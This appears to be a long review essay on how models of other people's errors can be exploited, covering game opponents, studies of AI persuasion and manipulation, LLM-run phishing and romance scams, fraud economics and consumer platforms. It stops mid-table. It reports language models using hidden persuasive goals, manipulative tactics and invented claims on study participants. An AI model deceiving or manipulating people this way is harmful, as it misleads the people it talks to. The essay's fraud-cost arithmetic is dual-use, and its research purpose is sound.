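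In one experiment, the opponent attacked only when it outnumbered the defenders by ten to one. An opponent model helped the evolutionary method only if it set this threshold at nine or ten to one. With any lower figure, the method did better by assuming that the opponent would never move. Tree search did better with any of the opponent models than without one. Goodman and Lucas suspected that the evolutionary method is more sensitive to errors in the model because it relies on predictions several actions ahead. Shorter plans reduced this sensitivity, but not enough to explain the whole difference.

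They then ran tournaments against a variety of opponents. The evolutionary method won 57.0% of its games without an opponent model and at most 53.9% with one. Tree search won 53.4% without a model and between 51.3% and 51.9% with one of the fixed models. It did best, at 54.5%, when it modeled the opponent as planning the same way it did. Someone trying to exploit an unknown opponent may therefore do better to assume competence than to guess at a particular weakness.

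A player who exploits an opponent's errors can be exploited in turn if the opponent improves, even if the player's model of those errors was correct. *Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (2020) examines strategies designed to profit from noisily rational opponents. In randomly generated zero-sum games, quantal Nash equilibrium, one of the standard solutions, was highly exploitable by a perfectly rational opponent. RQR, another method that starts from the same error model, was much less exploitable.

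### Using the same models to teach

McIlroy-Young and colleagues built their models of individual players to help people learn. A general Maia model and a personal one can both estimate how likely a player is to make a given blunder. If the personal model gives a much higher probability, the player has a weakness that others at their level don't share. The researchers suggest that these positions would make good exercises, because the player got them wrong, is likely to get them wrong again, and can probably learn to get them right, since similar players do. They did not test whether players who practise on them improve.

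An opponent preparing for a match would want the same list of positions. McIlroy-Young and colleagues acknowledge that someone could practise against a model of a particular player to beat them. Chess players have always studied their rivals' games, and everyone in a tournament accepts this, but a personal model could let anyone with the data and a computer prepare this way.

Joshi makes a similar suggestion about search-contempt. The algorithm looks for positions that a short search misjudges and a longer one gets right. Chess puzzles also fit this description. A coach could adjust the difficulty to suit a student by changing the lengths of the two searches.

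## Persuasion: how much a model of the listener adds

A chess engine wins far more often when it models its opponent's mistakes. A persuader might benefit similarly from knowing what a listener believes, what they value and where their reasoning goes wrong. But some arguments may work on almost everybody, and a persuader who has those hardly needs to know the listener. Anyone can use a good general argument without collecting the large amount of information needed to model a particular target.

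### A listener immune to rhetoric

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which general arguments don't work. The game tests planning theory of mind, the ability to understand how someone's beliefs and wishes lead to their choices and to use this to plan what to say to them. Most theory-of-mind tests for language models ask only for a prediction. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket, somebody moves it without her seeing, and the model must predict where she will look for it. A program can answer correctly without representing Sally's beliefs if it has learned that people look for things where they last saw them.

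In the game, a persuader and a target exchange messages about three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things. In one scenario, these are the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The persuader wins if the target chooses the proposal the persuader prefers.

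Suppose the persuader wants A, while the target, who values faster development, safety and public trust, initially prefers C. The persuader can win by revealing that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety. But if the persuader also reveals that B speeds up development and raises public trust, the target will choose B. In every game, the persuader must reveal two particular facts to win, revealing two others loses the game, and the remaining five make no difference. The persuader therefore loses by revealing either nothing or everything.

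Revealing facts at random seldom works. If someone draws n facts, possibly repeating themselves, their chance of winning is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the probability of mentioning neither losing fact. The second is the probability of mentioning both winning facts when choosing only from the other seven. The product is highest when n is 6, at about 7.5%.

The game has two versions. In the revealed version, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the hidden version, the persuader has to ask the target or infer this from the conversation.

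In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal according to its assigned values and the facts it had. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and rhetoric had no effect on it. Moore and colleagues compared 124 people with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The table shows how often the people and o3 each succeeded as persuaders in this experiment and the next two.

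| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot | Human | 29% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| Person with assigned values | Human | 34% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| Person with their own values | Human | 37% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 was very good at working out which facts would change the target's choice when it was given a model of the target, but it did no better than chance when it had to build that model itself.

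Part of the reason is that o3 asked less and disclosed more than people did. In the hidden version, people asked an average of 6.1 questions about what the bot knew or wanted and disclosed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts. Anyone who reveals five different facts at random has a one-in-six chance of avoiding both of the losing ones. In one game, o3 recommended a proposal three times on the grounds that it would speed up development and raise public trust, both of which the bot disliked, before asking what the bot thought of them.

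Moore and colleagues think people represent beliefs and wishes as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive strategies. They acknowledge that weak multi-step planning or the bot's unhelpful manner could also explain the result. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025), an earlier version of the work, found the same weakness in o1-preview, an older OpenAI model. Nobody seems to have published results for a model newer than o3, and current models may well ask better questions.

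### The same game with people

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot as the target. Moore and colleagues assigned each of them a set of values and offered them $1 every time they chose the best proposal according to those values. When the target's values and knowledge were hidden, o3 won 51% of the games and human persuaders won 34%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10). When they were revealed, o3's lead was larger and statistically significant.

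These percentages come from 184 of the 413 games, with between 35 and 62 for each combination of persuader and version. Players left 47 games unfinished, and the researchers excluded another 182 because the target's first choice, before any messages, did not fit the assigned values. Those exclusions are reasonable for a study of planning, because the result is hard to interpret when a target has misunderstood their role. But they also remove the people who had just made a mistake, who would especially interest an exploiter.

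In the hidden version, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game. People often volunteered what they wanted, so it hardly needed to ask. They also responded to arguments that the bot would have ignored. In one game about school lunches, o3 defended its proposal by claiming that the rival menu would cause 15–20% food waste, and that studies show too many choices lead children to pick less healthy food. Neither claim was among the facts of the game. The target replied that they were beginning to change their mind, and later agreed to o3's proposal.

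Moore and colleagues calculated what the rational bot would have chosen after each of these conversations. In the hidden version, it would have sided with o3 only 2% of the time, and with human persuaders just as rarely. Part of the gap comes from ties, because the bot kept its original choice when two proposals looked equally good, while a person could switch to please the persuader with no apparent loss.

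The targets were not obviously reasoning badly. They made the same choice as the bot in 61% of games, chose something that looked equally good in another 20%, and did better than the bot would have done in the remaining 19%. But under the game's rules, a fully informed target would always reject the persuader's proposal, so every win depended on the target not learning something. As with the silent key seller, whether this harmed the target depends on the comparison, because the proposal could be better for them than their first choice but worse than what they would have chosen with all the facts.

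In the third experiment, the targets kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey, so persuaders could change what people cared about as well as what they knew. With the survey answers visible, o3 won 94% of its games, but that was only 17 of 18. Moore and colleagues again excluded targets whose first choice didn't match their estimated values, which removed more than 70% of o3's completed games and about half of the human persuaders'. Only 146 of 422 games remained.

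In a reanalysis that included all completed games, o3 beat human persuaders in both versions of the third experiment, but it no longer did significantly better in the revealed version than in the hidden one (p = 0.13). Human persuaders did not benefit significantly from seeing the target's values and knowledge in any of the three experiments. A ready-made model of the listener was decisive for o3 against a perfectly logical target, but it is uncertain how much such a model helps in persuading real people.

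It is also unclear what made o3 so persuasive. Moore and colleagues suggest that it succeeded by flooding the conversation with information, but their statistical check gives this explanation little support. In the second experiment, o3's messages were about three times as long as those of human persuaders. After controlling for who was persuading, however, they found that longer messages were associated with less success in that experiment, and that the number of facts disclosed had no clear effect.

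### Messages tailored to a profile

Outside a game, an operator is more likely to have a profile of the target than a list of what the target knows and values. Language models can tailor a message to a profile at almost no cost, but the evidence on whether this makes it more persuasive is mixed.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents sociodemographic data about the participant. When GPT-4 with this data and humans were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Participants who debated GPT-4 with the data had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than those who debated a human without it (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%).

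*Tailored to you* (2026) describes experiments in which Sandra Matz and colleagues (2024) matched ChatGPT's messages to people's psychological profiles. People found the matched messages more persuasive than generic ones, and the matched messages had more effect on how much they were willing to pay or donate.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. They personalised some arguments to people's demographics or initial attitudes, by adding this information to the model's instructions or by training with it. According to *Tailored to you*, personalisation had a small effect compared with how the researchers trained the models and which rhetorical strategies they told the models to use. Much of the models' persuasiveness came from filling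 their replies with facts.

That general strategy is powerful even against skilled opponents. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the researchers instructed the AI to provide information, which earlier research had identified as the best strategy, and it changed people's minds more than the human persuaders did. The humans included professional canvassers, and the researchers held a four-round elimination tournament to find especially persuasive people. They also paid the human persuaders bonuses based on how well they did relative to the AI.

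In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) gave 835 people either a neutral text or texts that a model had personalised to them, on ten of the issues where opinions had changed most in Salvi and colleagues' work. GPT-4's personalised texts changed attitudes no more than the neutral text did. A small model trained on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.3 of a standard deviation more than the same model without that training. Every model in the experiment used personal profiles, so the results can't show how much the profiles contributed, but they show that having a profile is not enough to make a model's text more persuasive than a neutral one.

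### When the profile is wrong

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) compared messages based on a correct profile, a wrong profile and no profile. Each participant saw six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, and decided how much of a ten-cent bonus to give to each. People and GPT-4.5 had written posts for 24 demographic groups, defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Posts based on a wrong profile were written for the opposite kind of person. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see one written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

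In the first study, with 658 people, correctly personalised posts brought in no more than generic ones, while falsely personalised posts brought in less. In the second, with 642 people, correctly personalised posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, generic posts 11.1% and falsely personalised posts 11.0%. All of these differences are tiny, and even the gain from correct personalisation in the second study was about a quarter of a cent per post.

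In the second study, people rated GPT-4.5's personalised and generic posts as about equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, but rated its falsely personalised posts only 4.55. An operator who judged by these ratings would avoid profiles, because a correct one doesn't raise the rating and a wrong one lowers it. The donations in the same study suggest that profiles are worth using, because a correct one brings in slightly more money and a wrong one loses almost none.

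Whether GPT-4.5 or a person wrote the post mattered about as much as whether it was personalised. In the second study, GPT-4.5's posts received 13.3% of the bonus on average and human-written posts received 10.5%, even though the human writers were addressing people like themselves and could win a $10 prize for the most effective posts.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested advertisements matched to personality traits, with mixed results. GPT-3.5 wrote one-line phone advertisements aimed at people high in openness or in neuroticism. After reading the openness advertisement, people high in openness rated the product 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.71 for other people. But this compares different people reading the same advertisement, so the difference may just reflect open people being keener on new phones.

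The neuroticism advertisement did no better with the people it targeted. Their average intention to buy was lower than other people's, though not significantly. Of the two traits, neuroticism looks easier to exploit, so this is weak evidence against the idea that knowing someone's anxieties makes it easy to sell to them. Anxious people may be cautious about messages that play on their fears.

In a second experiment, Meguellati and colleagues dropped personalisation and tested advertisements based on general principles of persuasion. Of 800 participants, 59.1% preferred the AI-generated advertisement to one made by people. The AI did best with appeals to authority and popularity. It had no clear advantage with appeals to scarcity, and participants' comments suggested they distrusted that tactic whether AI or people used it. The results are not directly comparable with those of the first experiment,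 which used older models and different measures.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict may come from what each study compared.

| Study | Message fitted to | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Sociodemographic data | A human debater without the data | Personalised GPT-4 ahead |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Demographics or initial attitudes | Other ways of making a model persuasive | Small effect |
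| Dalmiere and colleagues | Individual profile | A neutral text | No effect for GPT-4 |
| Caffier and colleagues | Age, gender, politics and religiosity | Generic posts | No gain in one study, a small gain in the other |
| Meguellati and colleagues | Openness or neuroticism | The same advertisement shown to other people | Higher ratings for openness only |

Suppose a human debater moves listeners by an average of 5 points, a language model with no information about them moves them by 8, and the same model with a profile of them moves them by 9. The model with the profile beats the human by 4 points, but the profile accounts for only 1 of them. The most widely quoted figures from Salvi and colleagues likewise compare GPT-4 with personal data to human debaters. An earlier version of their paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), reported that GPT-4 without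 the data also did better than people, though not significantly (p = 0.31). That advantage may still be real, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4's success came from the data.

The choice of trait probably matters too. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites Teeny and Matz's argument that a message fitted to someone's age or gender shouldn't persuade them if they don't consider those traits important to the decision. Personality and moral values may be more relevant. The argument is consistent with the finding that demographic details added almost nothing when language models predicted individuals' choices in psychology experiments. For example, someone who knows that a man is over 55 and religious still knows little about why he hasn't donated to a cancer charity.

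What a listener has just said about charities may be much more useful than a profile of him. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) similarly argues that replies to hostile posts can be more persuasive when they take account of context. Profiles seem to add little in conversations, perhaps because even a model that starts with no information about the listener gains some from each reply, so the supposedly generic version is partly personalised by the end.

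Small effects are also hard to measure. Salvi and colleagues' confidence interval includes both a modest advantage and an enormous one. Combining studies should help, but too few exist. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found seven suitable studies comparing models with people, which supplied 12 estimates. On average, models and people were equally persuasive, although the results varied widely. Only one of the estimates involved personalisation, and it came from Salvi and colleagues.

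Taken at face value, the direct comparisons suggest that a correct demographic profile adds little to the persuasiveness of a well-written message. They are weaker evidence about the effect of richer information, such as years of messages or purchases. A large company might have such information, but these experiments did not use it.

### Manipulation without a profile

The Google DeepMind experiments that measured propensity and efficacy separately tested how much Gemini 3 Pro could influence people through conversation alone. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The studies did not vary what the model knew about the listener.

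Each participant first rated a belief on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal of moving the person towards one side. In one condition, it was instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, it had the same kind of goal, but its instructions didn't mention tactics and prohibited deceiving the person or inventing misinformation. A control group read about the topic on cards they turned over on screen. Afterwards, everyone stated their final view and decided whether to act on it, first by making a commitment in principle and then by committing money.

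Akbulut and colleagues found that the model could change both beliefs and behaviour. The results differed by domain and country, so evidence from political conversations in Britain may be a poor guide to health decisions in India.

The control group's cards also favoured one side, which strengthens the design because the comparison shows what talking to the model added to reading one-sided information. But a conversation can be longer than a set of cards and contain more arguments, and the model can respond to the person's own words, which may involve some modelling of the listener. The experiments do not separate these effects.

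Using manipulative tactics more often did not reliably make the model more effective, perhaps partly because Akbulut and colleagues' measure of efficacy counts every change of belief, including those made for good reasons. A tactic may also fail because it doesn't suit the listener. False urgency, for example, is unlikely to move someone who has already decided to wait. If so, a persuader who could tell which tactic would work on whom might succeed more often with fewer tactics. These experiments can't test that explanation because they didn't give some models better information about the listener than others.

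### Reading a listener's pulse

A profile describes someone in general, but Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, gave a chatbot information about how a listener was reacting in the moment. The 24 participants wore virtual reality headsets that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations of six to eight minutes, in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against an opinion they held.

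In two of the conversations, the chatbot received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during their latest turn, along with their resting averages. It also received instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its argument without mentioning the signals. In the other two, it received neither. Participants did not know about the sensing until halfway through the session.

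People moved towards the chatbot's view in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and in 12 of 46 without it (26%). They moved away from that view in six conversations in each condition. On average, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). Before people knew about the sensing, they also rated the chatbot as more persuasive with it (3.75 out of 7) than without it (2.33).

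The study does not establish that the chatbot read people's reactions and used them. The version without signals also lacked the instruction to think about the person's state, and that instruction might have helped by itself. The chatbot's style changed too: on average, 68% of its replies contained a question mark with sensing, compared with 92% without it. A chatbot that makes more statements may be more persuasive regardless of the listener's heart signals.

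Wei and colleagues separated the signals from the instruction in a preliminary test. Judges decided whether replies from four versions of the chatbot adapted to the speaker's emotions. They saw adaptation in 99.6% of cases when the chatbot had both the signals and the instruction, 15.1% with the instruction alone, 2.8% with the signals alone and 7.1% with neither. So the chatbot rarely adapted visibly without both. But the judges were not the people in the conversations, and nobody measured whether the adapted replies changed more minds.

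A better control would keep the instruction but give the chatbot signals from a different person. If listeners changed their minds just as often, their own signals would not have made the chatbot more persuasive. The experiment would also need more than the original 24 participants. It would have to assign topics at random, because those participants chose their own and discussed a different one in every conversation.

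After participants learned about the sensing, its advantage in their ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. The sensing's association with people's opinions did not clearly change. This might mean that disclosure makes people more critical of a chatbot without protecting them from it, but disclosure always came halfway through, so its effects can't be separated from those of fatigue and practice. One participant said they knew the chatbot was using their signals but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

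### Traits, states and reasoning errors

A persuader could try to infer a trait that usually lasts for years, such as openness or political ideology, or a momentary state, such as stress or doubt. It could also look for a reasoning error, which is a specific fault in how someone gets from what they know to what they decide. The person in the maze who overlooks the second door is making such an error, and nobody could deduce it from their personality or pulse.

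Many studies have tested whether knowing a listener's traits helps persuasion, but they usually asked participants about themselves and gave the answers to the persuader. Caffier and colleagues, for example, already knew each person's demographic group, so GPT-4.5 did not have to guess it. Their results therefore show how much a correct profile helps. An operator who had to infer the profile would sometimes get it wrong, which would reduce the benefit.

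The evidence on momentary states is much thinner. Wei and colleagues' experiment is small and doesn't isolate the effect of the signals. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tracks beliefs more directly. Participants repeatedly reported how much they believed a claim while GPT-5 tried to persuade them over four turns, and the researchers modelled how their beliefs changed. An accurate model of this kind could help a persuader drop an argument that wasn't working. But the participants had agreed to report their beliefs, which most targets outside an experiment would not do.

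None of these experiments tests whether modelling someone's reasoning errors makes persuasion stronger. In the revealed version of Moore and colleagues' game, the persuader can see which facts the target lacks, but lacking a fact is not a reasoning error. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries did exploit a learned model of human choices, but they did so by controlling rewards and the order of events, not through conversation.

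The closest evidence may come from attempts to correct people. Caffier and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues in which personalised conversations with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20% among 2,190 believers, and the effect lasted two months. Such conversations let a model address the faults in a person's own reasoning. But the overall reduction doesn't show how much of the effect came from addressing those faults and how much came from facts that would have persuaded most believers.

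To test directly how much a model of the listener adds, researchers could first find a specific error that each participant makes, such as ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test result. They would give one persuader a correct description of the error, another a description of somebody else's error, and a third no description. Comparing the first two persuaders with the third would show how much an accurate error model improves persuasion and how much a wrong one reduces it. Researchers could run the experiment once with persuaders trying to correct the error and once with persuaders trying to sell an unnecessary treatment, to find out whether the information helps an exploiter as much as a helper.

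## Fraud, selling and gambling: finding the person who will err

Someone who wants to profit from other people's mistakes can use an error model for selection, which means picking out people who are likely to err, or for adaptation, which means fitting an approach to the error a particular person is making. If the key seller could watch a thousand mazes at once, they could use selection to decide which doors to wait beside and adaptation to decide what to offer each person who got stuck. Selection requires only a rough probability of error for each person, while adaptation requires an account of what the person wants and what they have overlooked.

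The persuasion experiments studied adaptation, since the researchers had already chosen the participants. A fraudster usually has to select targets first, because hardly anyone they contact will ever send them money and they don't have time to spend hours on everybody else.

### Why scam emails are so implausible

In one well-known fraud, a stranger emails to offer a share of stolen riches in return for help. Most people recognise the story at once. Many senders even say they are writing from Nigeria, the country people associate with the fraud, when they could easily claim to be somewhere else.

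Herley, in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), argues that the absurdity helps the fraudster. Sending a million emails costs very little. As StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012) explains, the largest cost is dealing with the people who reply, some of whom later recognise the fraud and drop out without paying. Herley calls these people false positives, because the fraudster attacks them and gets nothing. A believable story attracts many of them, while an absurd one puts off almost everyone with any suspicion. The people who still reply are unusually likely to pay, and the fraudster needs no program to find them.

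Suppose a fraudster sends a million emails telling a plausible story (the figures here are hypothetical). Of the 10,000 people who reply, 100 will eventually pay $1,000 each. Each conversation costs $20 in labor, so the fraudster takes in $100,000, spends $200,000 and loses $100,000. With an absurd story, only 500 people reply and 50 of them pay, so the fraudster takes in $50,000, spends $10,000 and makes $40,000. The absurd story is more profitable because it avoids 95% of the conversations while losing only half of the victims.

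Herley also shows that fraud becomes much harder when potential victims are rare. With the figures above, a conversation is worth having only if there is at least a 2% chance that the person will pay. If one person in 100 is a potential victim, the fraudster needs evidence that roughly doubles the odds. If only one in 1,000 is, the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 20. Few victims show such clear signs, so a smaller share of them is worth pursuing. In Herley's example, a tenfold fall in the density of potential victims can reduce the number the fraudster finds by a factor of 1,000, because the share worth pursuing also falls a hundredfold.

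Herley describes a Catch-22 that fraudsters face when victims are very rare. A fraudster can't make money without an accurate way of recognising victims, but can only learn to recognise them by finding many of them.

### When conversation costs almost nothing

Now suppose that a language model handles the conversations for 50 cents each, and that the fraudster can buy an error model to pick out the most promising replies to the plausible email. The error model picks replies from 80 of the 100 people who would pay and from 5% of the 9,900 who wouldn't.

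| Strategy | Conversations | People who pay | Profit at $20 a conversation | Profit at $0.50 a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd email, answer everyone | 500 | 50 | $40,000 | $49,750 |
| Plausible email, answer everyone | 10,000 | 100 | −$100,000 | $95,000 |
| Plausible email, answer those the error model picks | 575 | 80 | $68,500 | $79,700 |

When people hold the conversations, the error model is the most profitable choice, bringing in $28,500 more than the absurd email. When a language model holds them, the most profitable choice is to answer everyone. Using the error model would then earn the fraudster about $15,000 less, because it excludes 20 victims to save on conversations that are nearly free. Answering everyone becomes the better choice when a conversation costs less than about $2.12.

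Selection is therefore less valuable when conversation costs less. The number of victims doubles from 50 to 100 compared with the absurd email, even though nobody is more gullible, because the fraudster can profitably talk to people who will probably see through the story. Lower costs also weaken the Catch-22, because a fraudster who answers everyone ends up with a record of who paid and who didn't, the data they would need to train an error model.

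The 50 cents in this example has to cover the full cost of a failed conversation, including the risk that somebody reports the fraudster to a bank or the police. If that risk costs the fraudster more than a couple of dollars per conversation, selecting targets becomes profitable again. Making fraud easier to report would then push fraudsters back towards approaching fewer people and choosing them more carefully.

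### Phishing emails written for one person

Adaptation used to be expensive too. Phishing means tricking people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Spear phishing is tailored to a particular person, so somebody used to have to research the target. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) estimated that an attacker using a language model would pay about $0.25 per ordinary phishing attack and $0.34 per fully automated spear phishing attack. At those prices, an attacker has little reason not to tailor every email.

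In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested such emails on 101 participants, divided into four groups. Of those who received arbitrary phishing emails, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails from a fully automated AI system, and 56% when a person helped the AI. The researchers report that these results were a clear improvement on similar studies from the year before.

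Combining these click rates with the 2023 prices gives a rough cost per click. An ordinary phishing attack at $0.25 with a 12% click rate costs about $2.08 per click, while a tailored one at $0.34 with a 54% click rate costs about $0.63. The click rates and prices come from different studies, and not every click leads to a theft, but the tailored attack would still be cheaper per click at three times its price.

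The groups were small, with about 25 people each if they were equal in size. That is enough to show that the tailored emails did much better than the arbitrary ones, but not to rank the AI against the experts, since one person could account for the difference between 54% and 56%. The language models of 2024 were also considerably weaker than today's.

The automated system did make inferences about its targets, gathering information about each one and compiling what Heiding and colleagues call a personalised vulnerability profile. The experiment shows that a program can carry out the whole process without help, but not that the profiles caused the extra clicks, which is what matters for error-aware inference. The arbitrary emails differed from the others in more than personalisation, and may simply have been worse. To isolate the effect of the profiles, the researchers would have needed another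 group who received emails of the same quality based on somebody else's profile.

A profile of someone's vulnerabilities may also contain no errors of reasoning. It could record only where the person works and which conference they recently went to. An email about the conference would work because it fits what the person is already trying to do, and it relies only on the very common mistake of not checking who sent a message.

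### Romance scams run by language models

In romance-baiting, the fraudster spends a long time building an emotional relationship with the target through messages, then steers them towards a fake investment platform. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) investigated how much of this work language models already do and how much more they could do.

The researchers collected accounts of how the scams operate, including cases of fraudsters using language models. According to these accounts, most of the labour goes into making contact and building trust, and these early stages are particularly easy to automate. In Herley's analysis, this labour is why selection matters so much. Human fraudsters can keep up only so many relationships at once, so they have to drop people who seem unlikely to pay, but a fraudster who uses a language model has less reason to drop anybody.

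The study then ran a controlled experiment in which people exchanged messages with a language model or a human operator for seven days. Participants trusted the language model significantly more on standard scales of emotional trust (p = 0.007), and 46% did something it asked of them, compared with 18% for the human.

Those large differences suggest that a language model can carry out the early part of such a scam without a person. But agreeing to a request in a study is a much smaller step than handing over savings, and a week is short for a relationship. The experiment also didn't compare a language model that models its target with one that doesn't, so it can't show whether such modeling made the difference. The language model might have inferred what each person was lonely or worried about and used it, or it might just have been more attentive, patient and fluent than a human operator.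 The accounts from real scams show that fraudsters use language models to talk to victims, but they don't show that the models infer anything about a particular victim's errors.

Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the week of conversations with a language model that had no memory of previous days. If people trusted it just as much, the original model's success would have depended little on what it had learned about them. The earlier persuasion results give some reason to expect this, since personal profiles did little to make a well-written message more persuasive.

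### Products that look better than they are

A legitimate business can profit from people's mistakes without lying to anyone. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, built a mathematical model of an online platform that repeatedly offers one of several products to a user. The user doesn't know how good each product is and learns slowly from experience. The learning is imperfect because some products have "glossiness", the researchers' term for anything that makes a product seem better than it is. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a shorter account of the work, gives as examples a product's appearance and the biases that lead people to temporarily overrate some kinds of goods.

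The platform has an advantage because it can see how similar users fared with the same products. It can therefore estimate how good and how glossy a product is before this user has tried it. Makhdoumi said in Duke Fuqua's *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* that the forces behind impulse buying are well known, and that platforms can predict them and may use them for gain.

The same information lets the platform steer the user towards good products or towards glossy ones. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the platform's data benefit users if the gloss wears off quickly but make them worse off if it lasts.

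A simplified example with hypothetical numbers shows why. A customer subscribes for a year and each month pays whatever the product seems to be worth. A sound product is worth $10 a month and seems to be. A glossy product is worth $2 a month but seems to be worth $14 until the customer sees its real value and starts paying only $2. A platform without data can't tell the two products apart, so it offers each to half of its customers. A platform with data offers everyone the product that earns more.

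| Gloss lasts | Revenue from sound product | Revenue from glossy product | Average customer loss, platform without data | Average customer loss, platform with data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $120 | $60 | $18 | $0 |
| 10 months | $120 | $144 | $60 | $120 |

When the gloss lasts three months, the platform earns more from a satisfied customer than from a disappointed one, so it uses its data to avoid the glossy product. Once the gloss lasts more than eight months, as in the ten-month row, the platform uses the same data to find the glossy product and offer it to everybody. Its motives and its knowledge of customers are the same in both rows.

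Acemoglu and colleagues also find that a platform with more products can manipulate users more intensively, because it can offer more of the low-quality, glossy ones. In the example, a platform with four glossy products could show each for three months, switching to the next just before the customer noticed its low quality. It would earn $168 over the year, more than it would from the sound product, even though no single product's gloss lasts long enough to be worth exploiting.

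Under the model, the risk is greater for products that people are slow to judge. People find out quickly whether they like a brand of coffee, so a platform that recommends coffee has good reason to be honest. They may take decades to find out whether they chose a good pension, and may never find out whether a food supplement did anything. This result is about a theoretical market, so it shows that a platform could profit in this way under certain conditions, not that any platform does.

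The platform in this model doesn't need to know which of its customers are easily fooled, because everyone who sees a glossy product overrates it. Other businesses make their money from the minority of customers who make mistakes, so they do have a reason to identify them.

### Charging the people who won't notice

Companies usually collect data about customers to learn what they like and how much they are willing to pay. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) examines what happens when companies instead learn which customers are naive, meaning they don't foresee what they will end up paying. For example, a naive customer might take out a credit card intending to clear the balance every month, and then not do it.

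Heidhues and Kőszegi find that both competitive companies and monopolies become more willing to distort a deal to profit from a customer's mistake when they know the customer is naive. Discriminating between customers by naivety never helps anyone without hurting someone else, and it sometimes hurts people without helping anyone. It also often reduces total welfare in cases where ordinary price discrimination, based on customers' preferences, would not.

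Credit is their main example. Lenders offer larger loans than would be best for society because naive borrowers then pay more interest than they expected. Suppose a bank can increase everybody's borrowing by x hundred dollars (the figures are again hypothetical). Each naive borrower pays an extra $20x in unexpected interest, while borrowers who plan properly pay nothing extra. This also costs the bank $5x² per customer, because some of the extra loans go unpaid and it has to offer better terms elsewhere to attract people.

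If half of the customers are naive and the bank can't tell which, it expects to gain 10x − 5x² per customer. This is highest when x is 1, so everyone borrows an extra $100 and the waste is $5 per customer. If the bank can tell, it leaves the careful customers alone and gains 20x − 5x² from each naive one, which is highest when x is 2. Naive customers now borrow an extra $200, and the waste is $20 for each of them, or $10 averaged over all customers. The bank's profit doubles from $5 to $10 per customer, and so does the waste. The interest doesn't count as waste because it only moves money from borrowers to the bank, but it is still a loss to the naive borrowers.

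Information about who is naive does not always do this kind of damage. *Naïveté-based discrimination* distinguishes cases by where the waste arises. If it arises only in dealings with sophisticated customers, perfect information about who is naive maximizes total welfare. For example, an airline might charge an outrageous fee for bags at the airport, which naive passengers pay and sophisticated ones go to a lot of trouble to avoid. If the airline knew exactly which passengers were which, it could stop charging the sophisticated ones, who would no longer waste that effort. Imperfect information often makes matters worse even in this case, and no real company's information is perfect. If the waste arises only in dealings with naive customers, the information has no effect on total welfare.

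These results concern total welfare, so they can be a poor guide to whether anyone has a complaint. The naive passengers are still paying the outrageous fee even when total welfare is highest. *Using Information about Naivete to Price Discriminate* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2014), an earlier draft, draws a sharper contrast with ordinary economics. In comparable markets where all customers are rational, sellers' information about them always increases social welfare. The draft lists markets where naivety seems to play an important role, including credit, banking, hotels, mobile phones and gambling.

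### Gambling data

Online gambling companies see their customers' behaviour in unusual detail, including every bet, deposit and loss, when it happened and what the customer did next. A person who is losing control of their gambling tends to deposit more and play more often, and marketing departments see the same behaviour as a sign of an excellent customer.

| What the company records | Possible use in marketing | Possible use in protection |
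|---|---|---|
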